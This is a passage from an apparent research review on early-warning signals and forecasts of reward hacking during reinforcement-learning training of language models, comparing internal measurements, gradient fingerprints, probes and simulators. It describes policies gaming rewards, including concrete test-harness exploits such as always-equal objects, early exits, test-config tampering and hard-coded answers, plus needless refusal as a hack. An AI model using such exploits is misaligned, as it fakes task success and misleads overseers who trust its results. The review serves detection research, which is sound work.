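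The sign of an advantage carries over better than its size. Ono and colleagues give only an approximate radius for standard GRPO, because changing the reward model's head also changes the standard deviation. But as long as the rewards in the group differ, the standard deviation is positive, so dividing by it can't change the advantage's sign. By their definition, the exact radius is then the same for GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

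This link does not hold in PPO, because its baseline comes from a value function. The four rewards from 0.80 to 0.83 are all better than expected if the value function predicts 0.79 at the start of a response, and all worse if it predicts 0.84. The signs of the advantages can therefore change because the value function is behind or ahead of the policy, even when the reward model stays the same. Many PPO implementations also rescale advantages across the batch, so whether an advantage crosses a threshold depends on what else is in the batch. Advantages can also differ in sign between tokens of one response. Ono and colleagues give an approximate formula for each token but ran no experiments with PPO.

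DPO computes no advantages. The preference data determine in advance which response in each pair the update favours, however far the policy moves. Quality can still decline. In the DPO run that Ono and colleagues used for comparison, the win rate reached 52.3% but ended at 49.2%. The radius in its simple form also cannot be used with a program-checked reward, which has no linear head.

### Advantages have not had a test as advance detectors

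A search found no study that tests an advantage-based quantity as an early-warning signal of reward hacking and reports both its lead time and its false-alarm rate. SignCert-PO, the shortcut penalty and Pref-GRPO all use advantages to reduce hacking. Deng and colleagues compare forecasts of hacking with real runs, but they build the forecasts from counts of correct, hacked and other responses.

Several research teams monitor how much rewards vary within a group of attempts at the same task. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tracks groups whose rewards are so similar that they provide almost no training signal. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) measures the share of advantages between −0.1 and 0.1 while training agents to operate phone apps. That share grew during training, and it grew most on tasks where nearly every attempt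 succeeded. It would also grow if every attempt hacked the reward successfully, so the measure can't distinguish reward hacking from real success at the task.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) presents the spread within groups of responses as a diagnostic for reward hacking. It tracks three models on school mathematics problems, using groups of 4 and 16. The spread was stable early in training but later departed from the predicted pattern. The paper attributes some of the late spikes to numerical artefacts that appear once the model answers nearly every problem correctly.

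The runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues with a planted bias would allow a proper test. Each response has a proxy score and a clean score, so someone could count the advantages with the wrong sign at every step and see how long before the onset of hacking the count rises. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require runs in which the proxy has errors but the policy never learns to exploit them, such as the two settings where hacking did not emerge. Runs without the planted bias could not provide this rate, because their two scores are identical and no sign is ever wrong.

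## Measurements inside the reward model and the policy

The reward model affects an advantage only through its final score. But both the reward model and the policy compute thousands of intermediate values, and several research teams have looked for signs of hacking in these values. They hope that when a policy starts to exploit its reward, the way it processes text will change before its responses look odd. Researchers need access to a network's weights to take these measurements, which developers have for their own models.

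### Outliers in a compressed reward model

Many of the features from which an ordinary reward model computes its score have little to do with what people prefer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that has to pass each response through a short list of 128 or 256 numbers. The possible values of this list form its latent space. For every response, the network computes a mean and a spread in this space, draws a random point from that distribution, and calculates the score from the point. Training maximises

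log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − β · (KL⁺ + KL⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic function. The KL terms measure how far each response's distribution lies from a standard normal distribution. The first part rewards correct rankings, and the second penalises the network for retaining information about the response. InfoRM therefore keeps mainly what helps it predict preferences.

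The researchers compared responses from policies before and after PPO. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the starting model's responses in the latent space, while most others stayed close to them. The 2024 conference version of this work measured this separation with a Cluster Separation Index. The researchers group the trained policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model, and add up the distances, weighted by cluster size. The index grows with the number of responses and the scale of the latent space, so a threshold from one experiment can't be used in another.

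The 2025 version introduces the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which is always a share between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass the starting model's responses through InfoRM, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their latent vectors.
2. For each response from the policy in training, with latent vector s, compute D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). D is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the starting model's responses vary little.
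3. Convert D² to a p-value. If the starting model's latent vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, their D² values follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. The p-value is then the chance that one of its responses would lie at least this far out.
4. Count the share of responses with p below 0.01. This share is the MOP.

If the normality assumption holds, a policy that has not changed will still have an MOP of about 1%. Because a few flagged responses are expected, an alarm has to react to a rise above that level.

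In many dimensions, a small error in this assumption can greatly change the share of outliers. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168, so a response at the cut-off is only 15% further from the centre than a typical one. If the true variance were 10% above the estimate, about 7% of unchanged responses would count as outliers instead of 1%. The researchers discard extreme points to bring the reference data closer to a normal distribution, but this can make Σ too small and so raise the share of false outliers. A team would do better to measure the base rate on fresh responses from the starting model than to assume 1%.

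Miao, Ding and colleagues tested four policies (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 15 datasets, and hacked responses were outliers in all 60 combinations. These combinations are less varied than they sound, because the researchers trained the policies on prompts from only two of the datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The other datasets supplied new prompts after training had finished. The researchers plotted MOP over the course of training on all 15 datasets for Llama2-7B but on only three for the other models.

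GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked based on three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. A fluent, relevant answer full of false claims would not be labelled as hacked, so the tests don't show whether such an answer would be an outlier.

MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. The researchers report that the rise coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this is true by definition because MOP counts outliers. The win rate as judged by GPT-4 is a more independent comparison, and it fell late in training when the policy used a standard reward model. The researchers don't report whether MOP rose before the win rate fell.

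The best evidence that MOP can warn in time comes from an early-stopping test. The researchers trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On both datasets they tried, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. MOP therefore gave a warning early enough to preserve some quality, though the description includes neither the MOP threshold nor a lead time.

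To use MOP elsewhere, a team has to train an InfoRM model. In the feature space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and the researchers conclude that MOP applies only to InfoRM's latent space. Even in that space, straight-line distance and cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

The team also needs a starting model that rarely hacks and human preference data, which it may not have if it trains on unit tests. If 5% of the starting model's responses already exploit the tests, the baseline for normal responses will include those exploits.

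### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Some of the same researchers looked for a signal in the policy itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, start from the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer of the network receives and passes on. They define its energy as the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. The energy loss in a layer is

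ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where h_in and h_out are the hidden states entering and leaving the layer. If a layer turned (2, −3, 1) into (1, −1, 0.5), its energy loss would be 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. For a whole response, the researchers average the loss over all tokens.

Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during PPO training in all four models tested (Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B), on both dialogue and summarisation. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns.

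Like the KL divergence, energy loss rises even while quality is still improving. The researchers therefore treat only an excessive increase as a sign of hacking, but they give no numerical threshold for "excessive". They support their definition by showing that hacked responses from the trained policies had higher energy losses than normal ones. To set a threshold from this comparison, a developer would first need labelled examples of hacking from a similar run.

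A limit on energy loss in raw units is also unlikely to suit another model, because energy is a sum over the whole hidden state. If one model's hidden state has twice as many entries as another's, and the entries are typically the same size, its energy is twice as high. Dividing the rise in energy loss by the standard deviation of the starting model's energy loss might help, but the researchers don't test this.

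For dialogue, GPT-4 again supplied the labels, and Miao, Zhang and colleagues report that they matched human judgement more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 could not identify hacked summaries precisely, so for summarisation they used InfoRM's outliers as the labels. The summarisation results therefore show that two internal measurements agree, which is weaker evidence that either detects hacking.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the signal. If X is the prompt and Y the response, their mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much the response depends on the prompt. The main theorem is

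I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant, and α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. The researchers argue that higher energy loss lowers this limit while ΔE is below −α, so responses become less relevant to the prompt.

But α is minus the average energy loss, so the expected square is the variance of energy loss across responses. Raising every response's energy loss by the same amount leaves the limit unchanged, so the theorem doesn't explain why a rising average should be a warning. A second theorem uses the energy of the layer's output instead. This fits the data better, because the rise in energy loss came largely from falling output energy. In three models, responses with excessive energy loss also depended less on their prompts, a finding that doesn't rely on either theorem.

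Their training method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the change in energy loss from the starting model. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those of ordinary PPO in 68% of comparisons and preferred PPO's in 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. (The remaining comparisons were ties.)

PPO with a length penalty still lost quality late in training, partly because the penalty does not prevent hacks such as excessive caution. Energy loss may therefore reveal some hacks that response length does not. But both measures become less useful as warning signals when training penalises them.

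Energy loss is the easiest of these measurements to use elsewhere because it needs no additional network, only the hidden states of the policy and the starting model on the same prompts. It still lacks a rule for when it should trigger a warning.

### Gradient fingerprints

InfoRM and energy loss come from experiments with trained reward models. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, study verifiable rewards, where a policy can write plausible reasoning but get its answer from a loophole. Their method, GRIFT, describes each response by how the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It constructs the fingerprint in three steps:

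1. Compare the hidden states of adjacent layers, and select the five layers that change them most.
2. Attach small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to these layers. Calculate the gradient for the adapters, which gives the direction of change that would raise the response's probability fastest.
3. Use a fixed random matrix to compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

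A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. The group with the higher share of apparently honest responses becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster.

The researchers tested GRIFT on three tasks with small Qwen models. For mathematics and code, they hid the correct answer in the prompt, for example as a problem ID. A response counts as a hack if it is correct with the true hint but wrong with a false one. The third task consists of multiple-choice logic questions, which a policy can answer correctly by guessing, so GPT-5 checked whether the reasoning supported the answer.

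One baseline was a language model that checks the reasoning for signs of hacking. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how early the policy can give the rewarded answer. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80 | about 60 | about 40 |
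| Code | about 80 | about 60 | about 10 |
| Mathematics, early steps | 77 at step 5, 76 at step 10 | at most 53 | at most 43 |

GRIFT's advantage doesn't seem to come from response length. At step 5 in mathematics, hacked responses averaged 299 words and honest ones 288. Gradients also contain information that hidden states alone do not, since clustering the hidden states of the same layers gave F1 scores of 65 and 66 at steps 5 and 10.

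But GRIFT's performance depends on the mix of responses. By step 20 in mathematics, 92% of responses were hacks, and its F1 fell to 16. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it divides uneven sets badly. In the logic task, a third group of fingerprints had appeared by step 25, and F1 had fallen from 83 to 77.

The scores are hard to compare between tasks because Wang, Pham and colleagues don't specify whether F1 measures detection of hacks or of honest responses. If 92% of responses are hacks, flagging every response gives an F1 of 96 for detecting hacks, so the reported 16 makes more sense as a score for detecting honest responses. In the logic task, 226 of the 258 responses analysed at step 5 were hacks, and flagging all 258 would score 93 for detecting hacks, above GRIFT's 83. The comparison with the baselines is more reliable, as long as all the methods were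 scored on the same responses with the same definition of F1.

GRIFT detects hacks after they begin but before they dominate training. At step 5 in mathematics, 109 of the 370 responses analysed were already hacks. GRIFT would also be a poor alarm for a whole run, because its rule always labels one of the two clusters as hacking, even if every response is honest. A team could require the judge to find clear hacks in that cluster before raising an alarm, but the false-alarm rate of such a rule is unknown.

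The judge's labels are also imperfect. In the code task, GPT-5.3 rated 94% to 100% of the sample from the honest cluster as honest, but only 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest according to the test with false hints. The clusters still differed greatly, as the honest share of the hacking cluster was below 10%.

This was enough to make GRIFT useful as a filter. The researchers stopped training before hacking dominated, removed the responses that GRIFT flagged, and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. Accuracy without the loophole rose from 30.5% to 37.1% in mathematics and from 19.6% to 23.3% in code. Continuing RL without a filter lowered it to 5.7% in mathematics and 16.2% in code.

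GRIFT needs no threshold from an earlier setup, because a team forms and labels new clusters at each checkpoint. This takes only 32 judgements, but the judge must recognise at least some hacks from their text. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers report 2.8 minutes per sample, so 500 responses would take almost a day on the same hardware.

### Hidden-state similarity and sparse autoencoders

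*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) compares the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. The hidden states were more similar when both responses had the same label ("preferred" or "rejected") than when their labels differed, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Responses with similar hidden states also received similar scores from the reward model.

This shows that hidden states contain information about preferences, but the researchers did not test whether similarity changes before hacking. A correlation with the reward model's scores would not help much, because a warning signal has to respond when those scores are wrong. They also used the hidden states to update the reward model during training, which improved results with RLOO, an algorithm whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses in its group.

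*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier uses these features to estimate, token by token, whether the model is hacking. Like activation probes for reasoning about exploits, the classifier first needs labelled examples of hacking. In tests on models that had already been fine-tuned, the approach worked in several model families.

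### What changed between the tests

| Measurement | Policies | Reward source | RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOP | Four models | Standard reward model and InfoRM | PPO |
| Energy loss | Four models | Trained reward models, two tasks | PPO |
| GRIFT | Small Qwen models | Program-checked answers, three tasks | GRPO for logic, no comparison |

Only the MOP tests compare reward models while keeping the policy and the measurement the same. Miao, Ding and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model, against InfoRM, and against InfoRM with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. GPT-4 labelled the responses in all three cases, and those it labelled as hacked were consistently outliers. With InfoRM alone, win rates held up on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts they fell somewhat towards the end of training, and some responses had also drifted from the starting model's.

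The low MOP in the InfoRM runs is weaker evidence than it appears, because InfoRM supplied both the reward and the measurement. With the added penalty, training directly reduced the distance that MOP depends on. The researchers also examined policies trained against ensembles and other reward models, but to save money they used outliers to judge how much those policies hacked. That comparison assumes that the signal carries over, so it can't test whether it does.

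All these reward models learned from the same preference data. A reward model trained on other data might reward a feature that InfoRM has discarded as irrelevant, and a policy that exploited this feature might not stand out in InfoRM's latent space.

Miao, Ding and colleagues test four policies and build each reward model from the same starting model as its policy, so the two change together. Similar results across the four pairs are encouraging for a team that changes both, but they don't show what happens when only one changes.

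None of these studies tests the same detector under different RL algorithms. MOP and energy loss don't use a value function or advantages, so a team could compute both in a GRPO run with the same formulas. A direct test would be to train the same starting policy against the same reward model, once with PPO and once with GRPO, and apply the MOP threshold from the PPO run to the GRPO run.

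## Forecasts of hacking onset in code training

The studies of internal measurements mostly relied on a language model to identify hacks. In code training, researchers can instead run every response against a complete test suite and count it as a hack if it fails that suite but passes the flawed tests used in training. This gives them a hack rate for the whole run, so they can compare a forecast with the step at which hacking took over. With rubric rewards, Wang, Hao and colleagues had to infer onset from a reward gap and the spread of a shortcut they had planted.

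The difference matters because noisy labels can make a forecast look better than it is. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained GPT-2-sized policies and counted a hack whenever the reward model's score for a prompt rose between two checkpoints while an LLM judge's score fell. A simple classifier predicted these events from the earlier checkpoint with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a random hack gets a higher risk score than a random non-hack, so guessing gives 0.5.) But five out of six alarms were false, and the test data came from the same runs as the training data. Some of the accuracy may also be an artefact, because if a response gets a low reward and a high judge score by chance, the reward is likely to rise and the judge score to fall at the next checkpoint, which counts as a hack.

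Even with a complete test suite, researchers have to define what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues count correct code as a hack if the model also wrote a test function that would accept wrong code, while Beigi and colleagues count any program that passes both sets of tests as honest. Their hack rates therefore measure somewhat different things.

### Asking the policy about known hacks

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test harness with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail it, or tamper with the configuration file of the testing tool. The researchers looked for a capability they call PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation), which has three parts:

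- Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a solution does the intended task.
- Proxy recognition is predicting whether the tests will accept it.
- Exploit reasoning is explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

They measured these abilities mainly with direct probes. At each checkpoint, the policy reads a problem with a solution from a fixed set and answers one question per ability, without seeing any test results. Two LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 5. Because the solutions never change, a change in the scores reflects a change in the policy. The joint score is the share of hacks in the set on which the policy scores at least 4 for all three abilities.

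| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment passes 0.25 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition passes 0.25 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning passes 0.25 | 103 |
| Joint score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

The 40-step lead described earlier came from the joint score. The researchers also found directions in the policy's activations that correspond to the three abilities, and these signals appeared 4 to 7 steps before the probe results. But they computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over, so a team could not have used them during its first run. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, which suggests that the policy uses these internal states when it hacks.

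An alarm at step 27, triggered by the early rise in correctness self-assessment, would mean only that the policy had begun to give definite opinions. The judges score whether the policy gives a clear, reasoned verdict, and their instructions don't require the verdict to be right. At step 40, the policy still defended the fixed hacks as correct solutions in 82% of cases. By step 200, it defended them in 14% and acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74%. Exploit reasoning is more specific, because a high score requires the policy to name the mechanism. It is also hard to monitor by reading the policy's ordinary reasoning, because about a third of what the probes elicited did not appear there.

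### Does the score add anything to the current hack rate?

Both the joint score and the hack rate rise during training, so the score might only reflect hacking that has already begun. To test this, Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by current hack rate and joint score. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
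|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high score but almost no hacking went on to hack more than checkpoints with a low score and a hack rate of 15% to 30%. The score therefore adds information about later hacking beyond what the current hack rate provides.

The score may still reflect little more than the training step. Among checkpoints with almost no hacking, those with high scores are probably the latest ones, and if all runs begin to hack at about the same time, the step count alone would also predict hacking. Ruling this out would require comparing checkpoints from the same step across runs that begin to hack at very different times. The researchers also report no false-alarm rate.

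*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* contains a stricter test, but of an alarm for training collapse in agents rather than for hacking in code. The researchers set the alarm's thresholds on four collapsed runs and then kept them fixed. The alarm sounds when the policy's output becomes less varied, the agent's predictions are nearly always right and its episodes run almost to the maximum length. It sounded 73, 53 and 13 steps before three further collapses, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Nobody has tested the joint score's threshold of 0.35 in this way.

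### When the reward changes

Beigi and colleagues copied the policy at step 180, when the hack rate was about 40% and the joint score was 0.74, and continued training each copy with a different reward.

| Reward after step 180 | Later hack rate | Later joint score |
|---|---|---|
| The same flawed tests | about 65% | 0.78 |
| The true reward | 3% | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% | about 0.15 |

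Training on the true reward nearly eliminated hacking within 20 steps but hardly changed the score. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

The joint score therefore measures whether the policy could exploit the tests, and whether it does so depends on the reward. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on through 80 steps of training with almost no hacking. Some teams would want that, because the policy could relapse quickly, but the alarm would have been wrong as a forecast of hacking under the corrected reward. The threshold did not carry over from the flawed reward to the corrected one, even though the policy, problems and algorithm were the same.

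The signal worked better when only the exploit changed. In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, and the policy switched to the one that remained, which soon accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Exploit reasoning about that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. That is much less warning than the original 40 steps, though these policies were already hacking when the reward changed. All three loopholes were known in advance, so the experiment can't show whether the score would rise before a policy discovered a fourth.

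### Results from other models

The order of the three abilities and the 40-step lead come only from the 14-billion-parameter model. Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models but report only how those runs ended.

| Model | Final joint score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

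The base versions of OLMo and Llama 3, both about the size of the 7B Qwen model, ended with scores of 0.60 to 0.65 and hack rates of 45% to 50%. High scores therefore accompanied hacking in three model families. The researchers also list a 32-billion-parameter model but give no result for it.

The Llama model in the table has the highest score but hacks less than the largest Qwen model. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly suppresses hacking. Similar scores can therefore correspond to quite different hack rates, and a threshold would need adjusting between models. Much of the difference between the 7B and 14B models may also come from instruction tuning rather than size. The 7B figure matches the score the researchers give for the base model, which instruction tuning raised to 0.74, while the 14B model was already instruction-tuned.

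### Simulating a run before it starts

Deng and colleagues try to forecast onset before training begins. Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the network itself. It tracks how likely the policy is to give a correct, hacked or other response to each training problem:

1. Sample the starting model on every problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. Take the problems that the planned run would use next, and draw simulated responses from their probabilities.
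3. Give each response its reward and normalise the rewards within the group, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the current batch.
5. Continue to the end of the schedule, and repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets.

For the update, the simulator adds an offset Δ to the starting log-odds of a hacked response against an "other" response, and another to those of a correct response. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

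Δ(next) = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η is the learning rate, A makes earlier changes grow or shrink, and b is the new push from the latest responses. Both A and b depend on which responses earned reward and on how strongly each problem influences the others, which the simulator learns from real runs. Suppose a problem starts with 1% hacks, 9% correct responses and 90% others. If the offset for hacks reaches 4.5 and the one for correct responses stays at zero, hacks become 90 times as likely relative to other responses and make up 48% of the total.

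The researchers collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes, two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and two loopholes. One loophole lets the model write its own test function, and the other lets it hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. The main evaluation used only the test-function loophole. They fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and forecast when hacking would begin in the larger model under eight recipes. They ran each of these recipes 10 times and compared the simulator with a more compute-intensive method, which used five of those runs to predict the other five.

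| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

One recipe, with a low learning rate, has zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Runs that don't reach onset are all assigned the last step of the schedule as their onset. Without this recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator's advantage doesn't depend on it.

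SimHack's advantage nearly disappears for the runs that hack early, which a cautious team would care about most. The second row scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, and it penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. On this measure, SimHack did only slightly better than five real runs on average, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

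The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take. The researchers don't report how much compute they used to sample the starting model. They drew 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, which equals the number generated in 17 average training runs. A team would therefore save the most compute when comparing many recipes for the same starting model.

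### What SimHack carries over, and what stayed the same

Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator in one setup and applied it unchanged to others, which few studies of warning signals do. The forecasts remained accurate when the model size, problem order, learning rate or number of responses per problem changed, but all the setups used the same algorithm, pool of problems and type of reward.

The simulator is limited to one pool of problems by design. It learns separate parameters for each problem, so a team with new problems would need new reference runs. The update rule imitates GRPO's normalised rewards. The researchers say the rule could be adapted to other algorithms, but they haven't tested this. The second loophole appears only in an illustration, for which they refitted the simulator on runs with that loophole, so there is no evidence that a simulator fitted to one loophole can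 forecast another.

Within these limits, the forecasts could guide training. The researchers used the simulator to choose four problem orders, and training with them delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orders. Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped late in training, where few correct answers competed with hacks. Sampling more responses per problem could also bring onset forward. If 1% of responses are hacks, the chance that a group contains at least one is 15% with 16 responses and 47% with 64.

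### The initial hack rate as a predictor

A forecast that takes even less compute would use only the starting model's hack rate. Deng and colleagues found this rate unreliable, but earlier work had found it informative. For the Prime Intellect blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word in each run.

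| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is perfect, but the lowest shares are very uncertain. They match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories, so a few different samples could have reversed the order of the first three words. The general trend is more reliable because the shares range from under 1% to over 80%. The rarest word was still spreading at step 100, when 47.7% of stories contained it, so a low initial rate did not make the exploit safe.

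These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues, because onset depends on both the starting rate of hacking and how fast it grows. Suppose one policy starts out hacking 0.1% of the time and another 1%. If each update multiplies the first policy's odds of hacking by 1.2 and the second's by 1.1, the first reaches 50% after about 38 updates and the second after about 48. The forest experiment changed the rewarded word and kept the task and training settings the same, so differences in the starting rate mattered most. Deng and colleagues changed the training recipe, which affects the speed of growth.

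Prime Intellect saw the same effect when it varied the difficulty of the legitimate task while keeping the prompts and the rewarded word, "silver", the same. When the model earned task reward only by meeting every requirement at once, which it almost never did, half the responses contained the word after 38 steps. This took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for each of seven requirements. The initial rate was the same in both cases, so it is a poor basis for comparing recipes, though a team can use it to compare exploits within one recipe.

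### Estimating the probability of rare hacks

If hacks are very rare, ordinary sampling may not find any. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate the probability of such rare hacks with importance sampling. This method draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common, then reweights them to correct for the change in distribution. Gradient fingerprints, by contrast, need responses that already contain hacks.

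The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions without any reasoning. They then let this copy, the donor, write reasoning for the same problems, and used its opening words to begin the original model's own reasoning. The original model completed the response, and each successful hack counted with the weight

p(opening) / q(opening)

where p is the probability of the opening under the original model and q is its probability under the donor. If the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the donor to begin that way, a hack counts as only 0.0001.

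The tests used GPT-OSS-20B and coding problems with known exploits. Early in training, the estimates were far too low.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimate at checkpoint 76 is not a valid probability. Importance sampling is correct on average in theory, but a few samples with huge weights can dominate the estimate, and most estimates are too low when the donor rarely produces the most likely routes to a hack. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful hacks involved no reasoning about exploits and looked like accidents, whereas the donor's openings mostly led the model towards deliberate cheating. By checkpoint 44, the share of hacks without such reasoning had fallen to 16.7%. The order was similar in the PRIME probes, where the policy at first defended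 hacks as correct and only later developed exploit reasoning.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. The AUC was 0.90 at the first cut-off and 1.00 at a slightly later one. It was lower with openings from an unrelated donor model (0.63 and 0.82) and with openings written by a prompted language model (0.27 and 0.52).

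The task was much easier than forecasting hacking in a real RL run. Hacking emerged in six of the 16 cases. Eight of the other 10 came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The AUC of 1.00 means that the method correctly ranked all 60 pairs of a case where hacking emerged and one where it didn't, but only 12 of those pairs compare exploits within the same training run.

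The training was also supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, with no reward for the model to hack. The group had wanted to use RL, but Qwen3 models learned to hack very slowly under RL unless the prompt told them to look for hacks (EleutherAI, *Investigating reward hacking*). The method therefore has no measured lead time for reward hacking. It also needs examples of each exploit to train the donor.

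### Variance and autocorrelation

Chauhan (2025), in *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, borrows a warning signal from ecology and climate science. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. Fluctuations then become larger, and each measurement becomes more like the one before. In the simplest model, a fluctuation x follows

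x(next) = φ · x + noise

where φ is the autocorrelation. The variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it roughly quadruples when φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Chauhan tracks the hack rate at each difficulty level, removes its trend and raises an alarm when the autocorrelation exceeds 0.7. He reports no false alarms and warnings 700 to 2,800 steps in advance. But when the reward depended only on the final answer, as it usually does with verifiable rewards, the alarm caught only a third of the transitions, which is probably one out of three because his table shows three transitions under that reward.

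The report is an unreviewed post on a personal website. Chauhan describes real training runs of 50 and 3,000 steps, but his main data, a table of hacking onsets, extend to step 8,000, and he doesn't explain how he obtained them. His result on variance comes from a 50-step run with one random seed, in which the reward varied 98 times as much when it depended only on the final answer as when it also assessed the reasoning steps. This compares two kinds of reward and doesn't show that variance rises before hacking.

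Variance in a measured hack rate can also rise without any tipping point. If a team samples 256 responses, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points when 1% are hacks and 2.5 points when 20% are. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is greatest when half the responses are hacks, so it tends to peak at onset if onset means reaching 50%. Prime Intellect saw this in its runs, where the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked no more than two steps from the hack's takeoff.

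Even in the fields where the idea originated, some transitions happen without critical slowing down. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, cite several observed cases and show that the warning signals can fall instead of rise. They simulated an animal population that was losing territory. As the range of safe population sizes narrowed, the population returned to equilibrium faster after each disturbance, but a smaller disturbance was enough to cause extinction. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, and all 5,000 simulated populations died out. An alarm triggered by a rise in either quantity would not have gone off. Titus and colleagues conclude that using these signals requires a reliable model of the system, and nobody has established such a model for the onset of hacking in RL training.

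## Reports from developers' own training runs

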